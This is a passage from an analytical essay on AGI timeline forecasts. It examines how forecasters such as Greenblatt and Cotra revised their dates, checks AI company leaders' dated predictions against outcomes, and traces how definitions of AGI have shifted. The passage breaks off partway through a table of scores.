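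His probability for the same milestone and deadline therefore went from 25% to 15% and back to 26% in little more than a year. His view had still changed, because the 25% covered four years and the 26% covered less than three, so the implied constant hazard rate rose from about 7% a year to about 10%.

Progress in 2025 had disappointed him, but the year finished strongly. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 both exceeded his expectations, and later Opus 4.6 did too. He now estimated the 2025 doubling time at about three and a half months, down from the four and a half he had reported in August.

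Greenblatt had also underestimated how well AI systems do on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check. On these, an AI system can write its own tests, run them, fix whatever fails and repeat, so a bad decision seldom ruins the project. For such tasks that need no new ideas, he had expected time horizons about four times as long as on METR's tasks. He now thought the factor was around 20 and might be well over 100.

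His own experiments showed how uneven these abilities were. He gave AI systems two software projects that would take people between 3 and 30 person-years, and judged that they completed 3 to 12 months of useful work. On an AI research task where earlier work had left little room for improvement, they made between a few days' and just over a week's progress, mainly because they were poor at finding and choosing ideas. Most AI R&D involves either expensive experiments or judgement about which ideas to pursue, and he thought this judgement was improving more slowly than other abilities. This helps explain why such startling software results moved his estimate only to 26%.

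In August, Greenblatt gave a 10% to 15% chance that superexponential growth would double the pace of horizon growth before AI systems could reliably do month-long tasks, while Kokotajlo gave about 35%. By the spring, Greenblatt thought growth was already superexponential on easily checked software tasks. This somewhat favours Kokotajlo, but only on the tasks where his view was most likely to be right.

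Some of the movement in Greenblatt's forecasts was noise, so changes of a few percentage points between his posts mean little. Commenting on the April update by Kokotajlo and colleagues, he gave early 2031 as his median for full automation, then partly withdrew it after thinking more carefully. His own post gives early 2031 for the easier parity milestone. He warns there that his views are not very stable and that a week's reflection had just moved them moderately later.

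He also predicted that by the end of 2026, AI systems would have a 50% horizon of years to decades on reasonably difficult software tasks that are easy to check and need no new ideas. This will be hard to grade without good benchmarks for such long tasks, and in August he had doubted that anyone would have them even for tasks a month long.

Greenblatt's next signpost is a fourfold productivity gain at Anthropic. It appears in the title of another April post, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive, I would radically shorten my timelines*. Anthropic had published a figure of that size for its Claude Mythos Preview model, and Greenblatt questioned what it meant. On one reading, the model would help Anthropic as much as having its technical staff do four hours of work in every hour.

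The evidence that moved him in November measured something else. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the report behind the AI 2027 authors' revision that month, estimated a doubling in the pace of Anthropic's progress. Staff could be four times as productive without quadrupling the pace of progress, because experiments also need computing power. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, he said he had been seriously wrong and called the report a big update towards superintelligence within one to two years. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

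### Later in 2025, earlier in 2026

The forecasters in the *Visualization* post changed direction at about the same times. Its chart, which also appears in FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?*, covers thirteen named people, the Metaculus community and the forecasting company FutureSearch. Between 2023 and 2025, the researcher Tamay Besiroglu moved his date later, against the general trend. During 2025, the Metaculus community, the forecaster Peter Wildeford and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, joined Kokotajlo and Lifland in moving later, and only Benjamin Todd moved earlier. Between January and April 2026, everyone who revised a forecast moved it earlier.

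This record contradicts the claim that forecasters only push their dates back. It is weaker evidence of how often people quietly abandon short timelines, because the chart includes only people who published at least two precise forecasts. Someone who predicted "AGI by 2027" in 2023 and then stopped talking about it would not appear. The chart also gives medians without reasons, so it doesn't show whether Wildeford or the Metaculus community had named a signpost in advance, as Greenblatt had.

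The fifteen forecasts are also not fifteen independent opinions, because the forecasters watch the same AI systems and read one another's work. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, her response to the METR report, Cotra (2026) thanked Greenblatt for help with modelling and Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments. If the forecasters all rely on one misleading benchmark, their forecasts will all move in the wrong direction.

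### A forecast for the 2050s that moved earlier

Ajeya Cotra wrote the best-known long forecast of the early 2020s, the 2020 Biological Anchors report. She estimated how much computation was needed to train a transformative AI system, using five guesses, including one based on the computing power of the human brain. She then calculated when AI developers would have that much. Epoch AI gives the report's median as 2052. By 2022, Cotra had moved her own median to 2040.

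Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* attributes most of the error in Cotra's forecast to one input, the rate of algorithmic progress. Her report counted "effective" computation, which grows when developers buy more computing power and when better algorithms get more out of it. Cotra came close on spending and on the price of computing power, but she assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year. Later measurements put the figure at about 200%, meaning that efficiency tripled each year.

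Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on a study of six image-recognition systems, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 system halved about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for a transformative system, partly because researchers could not directly optimise something nobody had built yet. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching the 2012 system was an easy task. Cotra had warned that she spent less time on this input than on any of the other main ones.

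By a rough calculation, replacing efficiency gains of 30% a year with the measured gains would move the date from 2052 to 2041. In the later measurements, physical computation for training grows by a factor of 3.6 a year. Efficiency gains of 30% raise combined growth to a factor of about 4.7 a year, and the measured gains raise it to 10.7. At constant rates, growth that takes 32 years at the slower pace takes about 21 at the faster one. The result matches Cotra's revised date partly by luck, since neither rate would hold for decades.

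In 2023 Tom Davidson published a version of the model that added AI's own contribution to AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. By spring 2026 Cotra's median for AI research parity, a different milestone, was early 2030. In November she wrote that naively extrapolating the acceleration METR had found would imply superintelligence within a year, which is more of a warning than a forecast.

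AGI has not arrived, so strictly speaking nothing has refuted Cotra's forecast of 2052. But other people could find the mistake within five years because she had published each input separately. If she had published only the date, they would have had nothing to check until AGI arrived or the 2050s began.

### Too jumpy or too slow?

The reversals of 2025 and 2026 could mean that forecasters overreact to the latest model. 80,000 Hours' *what the hell happened with agi timelines* contrasts "noisy swings in sentiment" with AI that has become a little more useful every month for years. If that is right, a forecaster who ignored each new release and followed the long trend would have done about as well with much smaller swings in their forecasts. The objection to benchmarks that Naam raised against AI 2027 would also apply to many of these revisions.

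Greenblatt's numbers alone don't show overreaction. By the same arithmetic as for Carlsmith's round trips, a consistent forecaster at 25% has at most an 88% chance of ever falling to 15%, and one at 15% has at most a 58% chance of ever rising to 26%. The chance of one such round trip can therefore be as high as about 51%. Several more would be needed to give good reason to suspect that he overreacts.

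Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs at TheZvi, thinks forecasters updated too slowly, and in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* he includes Greenblatt among them. A large update does not always mean the earlier forecast was a mistake, because surprising evidence should move even a careful forecaster a long way. But six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had estimated in the documentation for its Opus 5.5 model a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, above Greenblatt's whole range.

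Forecasters had some reason to wait for an outside check, since a company preparing to sell shares benefits from seeming to accelerate. But Anthropic also had a reason to understate the acceleration, because it had promised stronger safety measures once AI doubled the pace of its progress. In August it put the speed-up below a factor of 2, and METR got 1.97 when it analysed Anthropic's private figures.

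In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) updated strongly towards AI soon automating AI research, but only moderately towards an intelligence explosion afterwards. A doubling of the pace rules out the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments would already have prevented any large speed-up, but such a shortage could still arise later, as AI systems do more of the work.

Toby Ord has raised nearly the same doubt about the 2026 acceleration that Greenblatt raised about 2025. Greenblatt suspected that o3 had caused a single jump in an otherwise ordinary trend. Ord points out that Mythos came from a much larger training run, and that such runs usually bring a one-off gain. Allowing for that gain reduces the speed-up in Anthropic's test scores from about 2 times to about 1.4 times. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that the scores were not METR's main evidence,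 but Anthropic redacted most of the other evidence, so outsiders cannot check how well it answers Ord. Later models will provide a better test, because if Mythos was a one-off, scores should return to roughly their old rate of growth.

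## What became of the dated predictions of AI company leaders?

Leaders of AI companies have often predicted roughly what AI would do but expected it too early. In March 2025 Anthropic made the boldest of their dated predictions, writing that it expected "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027. It has not arrived, and 2026 is nearly over.

### One forecast, several strengths

In a summary of its advice to the White House, Anthropic wrote on its website, "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027." It used "powerful AI" to mean systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, use a computer in every way a person can, work alone for days or weeks, and control laboratory equipment and robots. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

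The website credits the forecast to Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, but he wrote there only that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" and might take much longer. Anthropic (2025) also used the weaker "could" in its formal submission, writing that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". Elsewhere in the submission, it stated without hedging that the technology "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029. Four days later, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), Amodei spoke of two, three or "maybe four years" and put his confidence at 70 or 80 percent. Someone 75% sure of powerful AI by March 2029 could easily give it only a 30% chance by early 2027.

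Amodei has since given later dates:

| Statement | Wording | Implied arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Website, March 2025 | "we expect" | late 2026 or early 2027 |
| Interview, March 2025 | two to four years, 70 or 80 percent confident | March 2027 to March 2029 |
| Essay, January 2026 | "could be as little as 1–2 years away" | 2027 or early 2028, or much later |
| Interview, February 2026 | a 50/50 hunch of one to two years, perhaps one to three | early 2027 to early 2029 |
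| Essay, June 2026 | "likely" if scaling laws hold for "a year or two longer" | mid-2027 to mid-2028 |

The January wording comes from Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*, and the June wording comes from his *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Fortune (2026) reported the January essay as predicting that AI as capable as all humans "will arrive within the next two years", but the essay presented this as a possibility.

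The middle of the range moved about eleven months later in the fifteen months between the website's forecast and the June essay. That is less than a constant hazard rate would produce and more than the uniform model would. In his interviews the far end of the range stayed at early 2029, although he sounded less sure of it the second time. Anthropic still had the original sentence on its website in November 2026, so it has neither withdrawn its date nor conceded that the date is slipping.

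### A test for July 2027

Ryan Greenblatt, whose own forecasts fell in 2025 and rose again in 2026, wrote a test for Anthropic's prediction in the autumn of 2025. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, he inferred that powerful AI should be able to do three things:

- carry out all or virtually all AI research and development without human help, about as fast as people would
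- do nearly all the remote work of a research organisation in most scientific fields, for any one organisation at a time
- do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely

Greenblatt would call the prediction clearly false if AI systems obviously could do none of these three things by the start of July 2027. He read "early 2027" as the first four months of the year and added two months to be charitable. But Anthropic's description requires all three abilities, as well as control of laboratory equipment, which he left out. If an AI system could run AI research but could not do most office jobs, the prediction would be neither clearly false by Greenblatt's standard nor true by Anthropic's description.

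The first ability should be the easiest to judge, at least for people who work at AI companies. The other two could take longer, because even a very capable system needs time to absorb the background knowledge a job requires. Anthropic never said it would release powerful AI, so it could have such a system while outsiders still argued about whether it existed. Greenblatt still expected strong public evidence to appear soon afterwards.

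If Amodei's prediction fails, he can't easily claim that the AI he predicted exists in secret. In February 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that if a country of geniuses existed, "Everyone in Washington would know it," and that it very clearly did not exist yet.

### Signs before the deadline

Greenblatt thought that Anthropic should have published intermediate predictions, and he was not aware of any for early 2026. So he wrote some on its behalf. He took the AI 2027 scenario, compressed it to about 60% of its length and worked backwards from powerful AI in March 2027:

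| Date | Speed-up of research engineers | What AI systems can do |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | most day-long engineering tasks |
| June 2026 | almost 3 times | most two-week tasks |
| September 2026 | about 5 times | most tasks that take many months |
| December 2026 | – | virtually all research engineering |
| February 2027 | – | virtually all AI research and development |

He put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at 6% and expected December 2026 to look like the table's entry for March. The METR trend pointed to AI systems that could complete 16-hour tasks half the time by the end of 2026, which is far short of automating a company's engineering. Full automation also requires beating the best engineers at the hardest tasks. He thought AI might then need another one to four years before it could do everything else on Anthropic's list.

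The evidence from late 2026 is mixed. In September OpenAI reported that more than half of its researchers' successful four-to-eight-hour agent tasks over the previous six months had needed human intervention. That looks nothing like the September entry in the table. But Greenblatt had also guessed that making engineers ten times faster would speed up AI progress by only about 70%. In November the AI 2027 authors calculated from METR's report on Anthropic that AI was speeding up progress by about 70%. By Greenblatt's conversion, Anthropic's engineers would already be ahead of the September entry. Or his conversion may have been wrong, and smaller gains for engineers speed up research more than he thought.

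Since METR's report, Greenblatt has moved strongly towards expecting superintelligence within one to two years. His 6% estimate is therefore out of date, but even one year from November 2026 is later than July 2027. He had also written that if the June 2026 entry came true on time, he would raise his estimate for early 2027 only to about 15%. AI 2027 forecasts a Superhuman AI Researcher at some point in 2027, and Greenblatt considers powerful AI more capable than that. The July 2027 prediction is still more likely to miss than to come true.

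A miss would count more against Anthropic if it is judged by its sentence saying "we expect" than by the one saying "could". Greenblatt supposed that "we expect" meant about 50%. If so, a miss would favour his 6% forecast by 0.94/0.50, or about 1.9 to 1, and a hit would favour Anthropic's by more than 8 to 1. If "could" meant 25%, the ratios would be 1.25 to 1 for a miss and about 4 to 1 for a hit.

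### Four predictions with earlier deadlines

| Prediction | Wording | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" | September 2025 | missed for programmers in general, disputed for Anthropic |
| Sam Altman, January 2025 | "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" | end of 2025 | agents on time, most of their effect later |
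| Elon Musk, March 2024 | "smarter than any single human next year" | end of 2025 | missed |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | "automated research intern" | September 2026 | met, by OpenAI's own measurements |

### Whose code?

Amodei made the code prediction in the same Council on Foreign Relations interview. He thought AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months, and that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where it wrote essentially all of it. In February 2026 he told Patel that the 90% prediction had come true "at least at some places", which he identified as Anthropic and many of its customers. He also said he had made the prediction eight or nine months earlier, but it had been eleven.

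He had originally said "the code" in an answer about what AI would do to jobs, and most listeners would have taken that to mean code in general. The prediction failed on that reading. Even in June 2026, nine months after the deadline, he claimed only that AI was writing "most of the code at major AI companies".

Whether the prediction came true for Anthropic alone depends on which code counts. In autumn 2025, Greenblatt believed that AI probably wrote a majority of the code that Anthropic's staff added to the company's shared codebase, and a larger share of their single-use scripts. He judged that the prediction of 90% had not come true, though he called the situation somewhat complicated.

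Amodei complains that people thought he was predicting the loss of 90% of software engineers' jobs, and the transcript supports him. In the same answer, he said that programmers would still have to decide what to build and how it should fit together, and that AI would make them more productive for a while. He now calls the share of lines written by AI "a very weak criterion". Patel pointed out that compilers have, in one sense, long written all the code, since they translate programmers' instructions into machine code. Anthropic's employees reported in 2025 that AI sped them up by only 20% to 40%, even though it wrote so much of their code.

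The prediction for March 2026 can't strictly be falsified, because it was worded with "may". It also looked premature. In February, Amodei could point to engineers at Anthropic who no longer wrote any code, but he described going from 90% to 100% as a big step.

### Agents that joined the workforce late

Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on his blog that the first agents might join the workforce in 2025 and "materially change the output of companies". An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps without waiting for instructions at each one. The prediction about output is more substantive than the one about joining the workforce, which a single company using a single agent would satisfy. Altman also put "join the workforce" in quotation marks.

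His own company is a good place to check it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that at the start of 2026 the typical researcher there used coding agents "only in modest amounts". By mid-August, agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour in OpenAI's research organisation, and the typical researcher was using more than $600 worth of computation a day at OpenAI's customer prices. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that the 3.1 figure measures how much work people hand to agents, not how many people the agents could replace.

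Anthropic's experience was similar. In February 2026, Amodei estimated that coding models were speeding up the company's work by 15% to 20% overall. Six months earlier, he said, the speedup was perhaps 5%, which "doesn't register". If agents had little measurable effect inside the companies that built them for most of 2025, they are unlikely to have changed the output of many other companies that year. The change Altman described reached OpenAI's researchers about half a year late.

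### Musk's next year

Elon Musk, the founder of the AI company xAI, has repeatedly forecast AI smarter than any human. In July 2020 he told the New York Times that AI would be vastly smarter than people in less than five years. In March 2024 he wrote on X that AI would probably be smarter than any single human "next year", meaning 2025. At Davos in January 2026, he said that this might happen by the end of 2026 and would happen "no later than next year", meaning 2027.

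Musk didn't define "smarter". Computers have beaten the best humans at chess for decades, so the phrase must mean something closer to being better at every kind of thinking. On that reading, his prediction for 2025 was wrong. A few weeks after the date passed, Amodei, who has a strong commercial incentive to say that AGI is here, told Patel, "I don't believe we're basically at AGI."

If "probably" meant 60%, the miss in 2025 favours a skeptic who had said 1% by 0.99/0.40, or about 2.5 to 1. In the 22 months since then, Musk's date has moved one to two years later, so his forecast horizon has stayed nearly constant. The 2026 date has a few weeks left. Some people already claim that AGI has arrived, so without a definition he could count either year as a success.

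### An exam that OpenAI marked itself

OpenAI's target for September 2026 had a clearer outcome. In an October 2025 livestream, Sam Altman described plans for an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028 (Harvey, 2025, *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*). On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal "according to our measurements".

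OpenAI defined a research intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The published evidence is thinner for tasks of that length. The intervention rate OpenAI discusses is for tasks of four to eight hours. An AI classifier judged whether the agents had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. It described its measurement efforts as preliminary.

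Frequent human help is consistent with the claim, since the definition allows for human direction and real interns also need a lot of help. But OpenAI set the goal, defined the intern, collected the data and announced the result, and outsiders can't repeat the measurements. OpenAI probably met a modest standard on time. Harvey described the 2028 system as one that handles entire research projects by itself, a standard that will be much harder to meet by defining it generously.

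### Goals and forecasts

When Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, presented the company's dates in 2025, he called them "internal goals" and said they might be quite wrong. A company can direct money and staff towards a goal, and it can choose a goal it expects to reach, so meeting one shows less forecasting skill than correctly predicting something beyond the company's control.

Anthropic's "we expect" is a forecast, but Anthropic can influence whether it comes true. A company that deliberately slows down will miss its date without having misjudged the technology, which gives it a possible excuse. In September, Amodei said, "We need to slow down" (CBS News, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, 2026). Pachocki called for a voluntary slowdown the same month (Kahn, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, 2026).

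So far, deliberate slowing explains little of the delay. METR found that progress at Anthropic was still speeding up in October. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks over the summer and later restricted work on its Astra model. In the training workloads OpenAI analysed, the computing power used for Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week, but other models received about 85% of what Astra had lost. If governments or companies impose a much larger slowdown before July 2027, Anthropic will have a better excuse, provided it can show how far along it was when the slowdown began.

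### Late or wrong?

A forecaster whose prediction comes true a few months late understands the technology better than one whose prediction never comes true. Amodei's record contains several near misses and at least one clear success. In 2023 he told Patel that in about three years an AI system would be hard to distinguish from a well-educated person in an hour's conversation. Patel agrees that this came true but finds it unsatisfying, because he had assumed that such a system could also automate much of white-collar work. Fortune similarly judges Amodei's predictions to be largely accurate about what AI systems can do and less accurate about their effects on the world.

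Being a few months late is a large error when the forecast covered only a few months. Suppose AI began writing 90% of Anthropic's code just before Amodei said so in February 2026. It would then have taken eleven months, nearly twice the forecast maximum of six. If powerful AI takes longer than forecast in the same proportion, the two years from March 2025 to March 2027 become more than three and a half, and it arrives near the end of 2028. One case isn't enough to determine how much to adjust other forecasts, but anyone who excuses the code prediction as slightly late should expect a delay of more than a few months for powerful AI.

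### What the money explains

Amodei has a financial interest in optimism. In November 2026, in a video for investors in Anthropic's coming share sale, he predicted that cancer and Alzheimer's would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade. Based on the share numbers and prices in Financial Express' *'Cancer, Alzheimer's will be relics of the past'*, Anthropic planned to raise between $56 billion and $63 billion. Anthropic also used the March 2025 forecast to argue for tighter export controls on chips and for 50 gigawatts of new electricity supply.

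If Amodei's motives would have led him to name an early date whatever he believed, his prediction is little evidence that AGI is near, though it isn't evidence that AGI is far away either. Benjamin Todd found that company leaders overestimated recent progress only slightly, which suggests that any bias has so far been small.

Anthropic's spending is another check on whether Amodei believes his own forecasts. Patel asked why Anthropic was not buying far more computing power if powerful AI was a year or two away. Amodei answered that companies must order data centres a year or two ahead and that revenue might arrive well after the technology does. If a company bought computing power expecting powerful AI in mid-2027 and it came in mid-2028, he said, "you go bankrupt." Patel replied that the same caution would make sense for someone who thought the large profits were ten years away. Amodei disagreed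 and made a new prediction, saying he could hardly imagine the industry not earning trillions of dollars in revenue before 2030.

His spending is consistent with a sincere 50/50 hunch, because a company that would be ruined by a one-year error can't bet everything on even odds. The spending is much harder to reconcile with the confident statement that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027".

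## Is AGI redefined as the predicted dates approach?

A forecaster whose predicted date for AGI is approaching can change the milestone instead of the date. She can choose an easier milestone and declare success, or switch to a new milestone with a later date so that the old forecast lapses without anyone grading it. She can also drop the term AGI on the grounds that it was never useful.

Suppose a believer gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and a skeptic gave it 5%, both meaning AI that can do nearly all remote jobs. If it arrived by then, the result would favour the believer by 10 to 1. Now suppose both would have given 95% to something easier, such as AI that passes most professional exams. If the believer calls that AGI in 2027 and claims to have been right, she is claiming 10 to 1 credit for a result that both forecasters thought equally likely.

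AGI has never had one agreed meaning, so it is hard to prove that a forecaster has changed the definition. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI’*, traces the term to 1997, when graduate student Mark Gubrud used it for systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed". Shane Legg independently coined it a few years later. Legg now describes AGI as an agent that can do the cognitive things people can typically do, which he calls a minimum. Matching a typical person is a much lower standard than matching a top expert, and a forecaster who never said which she meant can choose afterwards.

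In March 2026 Legg and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a firmer test for AGI. To pass, an AI system would have to match the median adult in each of ten mental faculties, including memory, learning and social cognition. Legg has long forecast AGI for 2028. The test makes his forecast easier to refute, because he helped write it about two years before that date, while AI systems still failed it.

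### OpenAI's definitions

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* instead describes it as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". Speaking to Information Age, Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked which humans OpenAI means and what the systems would be smarter at. She also objects that the charter's wording makes general intelligence depend on what labour markets happen to reward.

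The definition of AGI soon had financial consequences. Willison (2026) recounts in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that Microsoft became OpenAI's preferred partner for selling its "pre-AGI technologies" in 2019. Microsoft's licences would not cover AGI itself, and VentureBeat reported that the six members of OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when the company had attained it.

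The next definition is known only from a leak. In December 2024, the technology publication The Information reported on an undisclosed 2023 agreement, citing documents that OpenAI had given to investors. Under that agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, this threshold was in addition to a requirement much like the charter's. The companies have confirmed less; their joint statement in February referred to a "contractual definition of AGI" and said it had not changed (Microsoft and OpenAI, 2026).

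Kahn notes that OpenAI was far from $100 billion in profit, since it reportedly took in $13 billion in 2025 and still burned through $8 billion. But the reported wording concerns the *ability* to generate profits, so OpenAI might have argued that a system qualified before it had earned that much. Profit is also a poor measure of intelligence, because a company could make $100 billion from a narrow product, or very little from a highly intelligent one that its competitors also sold.

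In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft would receive a share of OpenAI's revenue until the panel verified AGI, and would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI had a financial reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft had a reason to dispute it, so an outside judge was an improvement. The announcement did not name the experts or the criteria they would use.

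The arrangement lasted six months, until OpenAI (2026) published new terms on April 27, 2026. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and Microsoft's licence, which is no longer exclusive, runs through 2032. The announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison infers that the AGI clause is no longer in force, which is reasonable, though neither company said so. *Our structure*, OpenAI's current account of its governance, doesn't specify who would decide that AGI had arrived.

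These changes don't look like attempts to save a forecast. The charter's definition stayed the same throughout, and the contract changed because two companies were bargaining over money. The changes do affect forecasts indirectly. A declaration of AGI would have gone to a panel under the October 2025 terms, and a large partner stood to lose from it. OpenAI can now announce AGI without triggering any outside check under the published 2026 terms.

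OpenAI has also started to prefer milestones other than AGI. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that the principles the company issued in April focus less on a future AGI than its charter did. According to The Decoder, Altman and Pachocki would rather build an autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 than try to satisfy everyone with a definition of AGI. But they would wait until then to "define what that means" for the AI researcher, so a vague milestone is being replaced with one that has no definition until its deadline.

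### Announcing that AGI has arrived

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said twice in 2026 that AGI had arrived. The first time was in March, in an exchange recorded in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang*. Fridman asked how far away an AI system was that could "essentially do your job", which he described as starting, growing and running a technology company worth more than a billion dollars. "I think it's now," Huang replied. "I think we've achieved AGI."

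Huang then explained that Fridman had said a billion but "didn't say forever". He said an AI agent might make a simple app that billions of people paid 50 cents for before it went out of business, but he gave no example. He then put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at "zero percent". By Huang's account, AGI had therefore arrived if it meant making one briefly successful app, but not if it meant doing his job, although Fridman had presented the two as the same test.

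Huang had used another definition in March 2024, when he said at Stanford University that within five years AI might pass any test people take. He announced AGI two years later on different grounds, so the announcement doesn't show that his forecast came true early.

The second round of claims followed the release of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on September 3. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", and that people might later trace the creation of AGI to around this model. The first claim can't be refuted because it is about what is reasonable to feel. Brockman cited Astra's skill at operating a computer and its score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, as support. Neither shows that Astra outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

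Three days later Huang posted on X that "AGI has arrived". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* notes that he gave no definition. Within hours, Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Fortune (2026) reports that Marcus also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive. Huang plainly did, because his post said the model was trained on 100,000 Nvidia chips. TechSpot adds that on a recent earnings call Huang had called the AGI milestone senseless.

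The remaining way to avoid a failed forecast is to dismiss the term, and Altman had already done so. On a podcast shortly before the Astra claims, he called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", while suggesting it was "sort of" here or at least close. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, agreed with Altman's description but told Information Age that the term still matters to OpenAI, which has to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money.

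ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, was more careful than the people citing it. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It called Astra's results a major milestone but said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. When it launched the benchmark, it had warned that a perfect score would not prove AGI. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that the evidence was not there yet, according to The Next Web (2026).

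If a definition of AGI includes "any skill", no single benchmark can confirm that an AI system meets it, but one skill that people pick up easily and the system cannot would refute the claim. Walsh used the same logic when he promised to eat his hat if nobody could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Marcus's own standard is less definite. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that claims of AGI confuse benchmark scores with real-world flexibility, which they consider central to AGI. Flexibility comes in degrees, so a critic could always ask for more of it.

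All these people could have agreed on every measurement of Astra and still disagreed about whether it was AGI. This makes the State of AI Report's two-word prediction, "AGI 2027," hard to grade. Depending on how strict they are, graders could cite Huang to mark it correct before 2027 begins or Walsh to mark it wrong when the year ends.

### Two questions with fixed criteria

Metaculus avoids this by writing the conditions down in advance. Its two main AGI questions date from 2020, and each requires a single unified system to meet four conditions:

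| | "Weakly general AI" | "General AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, against judges trying to expose it |
| Language or knowledge | 90% on a hard set of Winograd problems, which involve working out what a pronoun refers to | on the MMLU multiple-choice exam, 75% in every subject and 90% on average |
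| Mathematics or coding | 75th percentile on the SAT mathematics section, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | 90% on interview-level problems in the APPS coding test, at the first attempt |
| Action | explore all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge within 100 hours of play | assemble a detailed model car from instructions |

Nobody can quietly lower these standards, but several of the conditions are outdated. The Loebner Prize, an annual contest for chatbots, was last held in 2019. A similar contest would also count, but someone would have to hold one. GPT-4 scored 87.5% on one large set of Winograd problems in 2023, just below the required score, and AI companies have since moved on to harder tests.

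The SAT condition is the strangest because it requires that a system has seen only a few SAT exams in training. That made sense in 2020, but AI companies now train their systems on much of the public internet, which contains far more than ten SAT papers, and they seldom disclose exactly what they used. A system could answer every question correctly, and there might still be no way to show that it met the condition.

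This suggests another reason why the median for weakly general AI stayed about two years away for most of a year. Some forecasters may have been predicting when anyone would run an unfashionable set of tests. Under the rules, a credible statement from a developer that its system meets the criteria can also settle the question, as can a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts. These alternatives could stop the question from staying open forever, but they bring back some of the judgement that fixed criteria were meant to remove. A post saying only "AGI has arrived" would not be enough, because the developer has to vouch for the four conditions.

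The harder question has a similar problem with MMLU. In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema and colleagues rechecked a sample of MMLU questions and found errors in 57% of those on virology. If enough of the answer key were wrong, a system that knew every right answer could score below 75% in that subject and so fail the whole question.

Because of the model car, an AI system that did all the work of an AI company but couldn't control a robot would also not count as AGI, though most people who worry about short timelines would say that AGI had arrived. But none of the eight conditions requires a system to work on one project for weeks or to remember what it learned last month, so a system could meet them all and still be unable to do most jobs.

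Requiring all four conditions also makes the date later than requiring any one of them. If each condition has an 80% chance of being met by a given year, and the four are independent, the chance that all are met by then is only 41%. The date depends largely on the slowest condition, which may be the one people care about least.

### A score out of 100

In October 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Yoshua Bengio and many co-authors, including Marcus, published *A Definition of AGI*, which replaces the yes-or-no question of whether a system is AGI with a percentage. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They divide this into ten abilities taken from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built by studying which test scores rise and fall together. Each ability is worth ten points, split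 among narrower skills, and a system earns points according to how it does on tests of those skills.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
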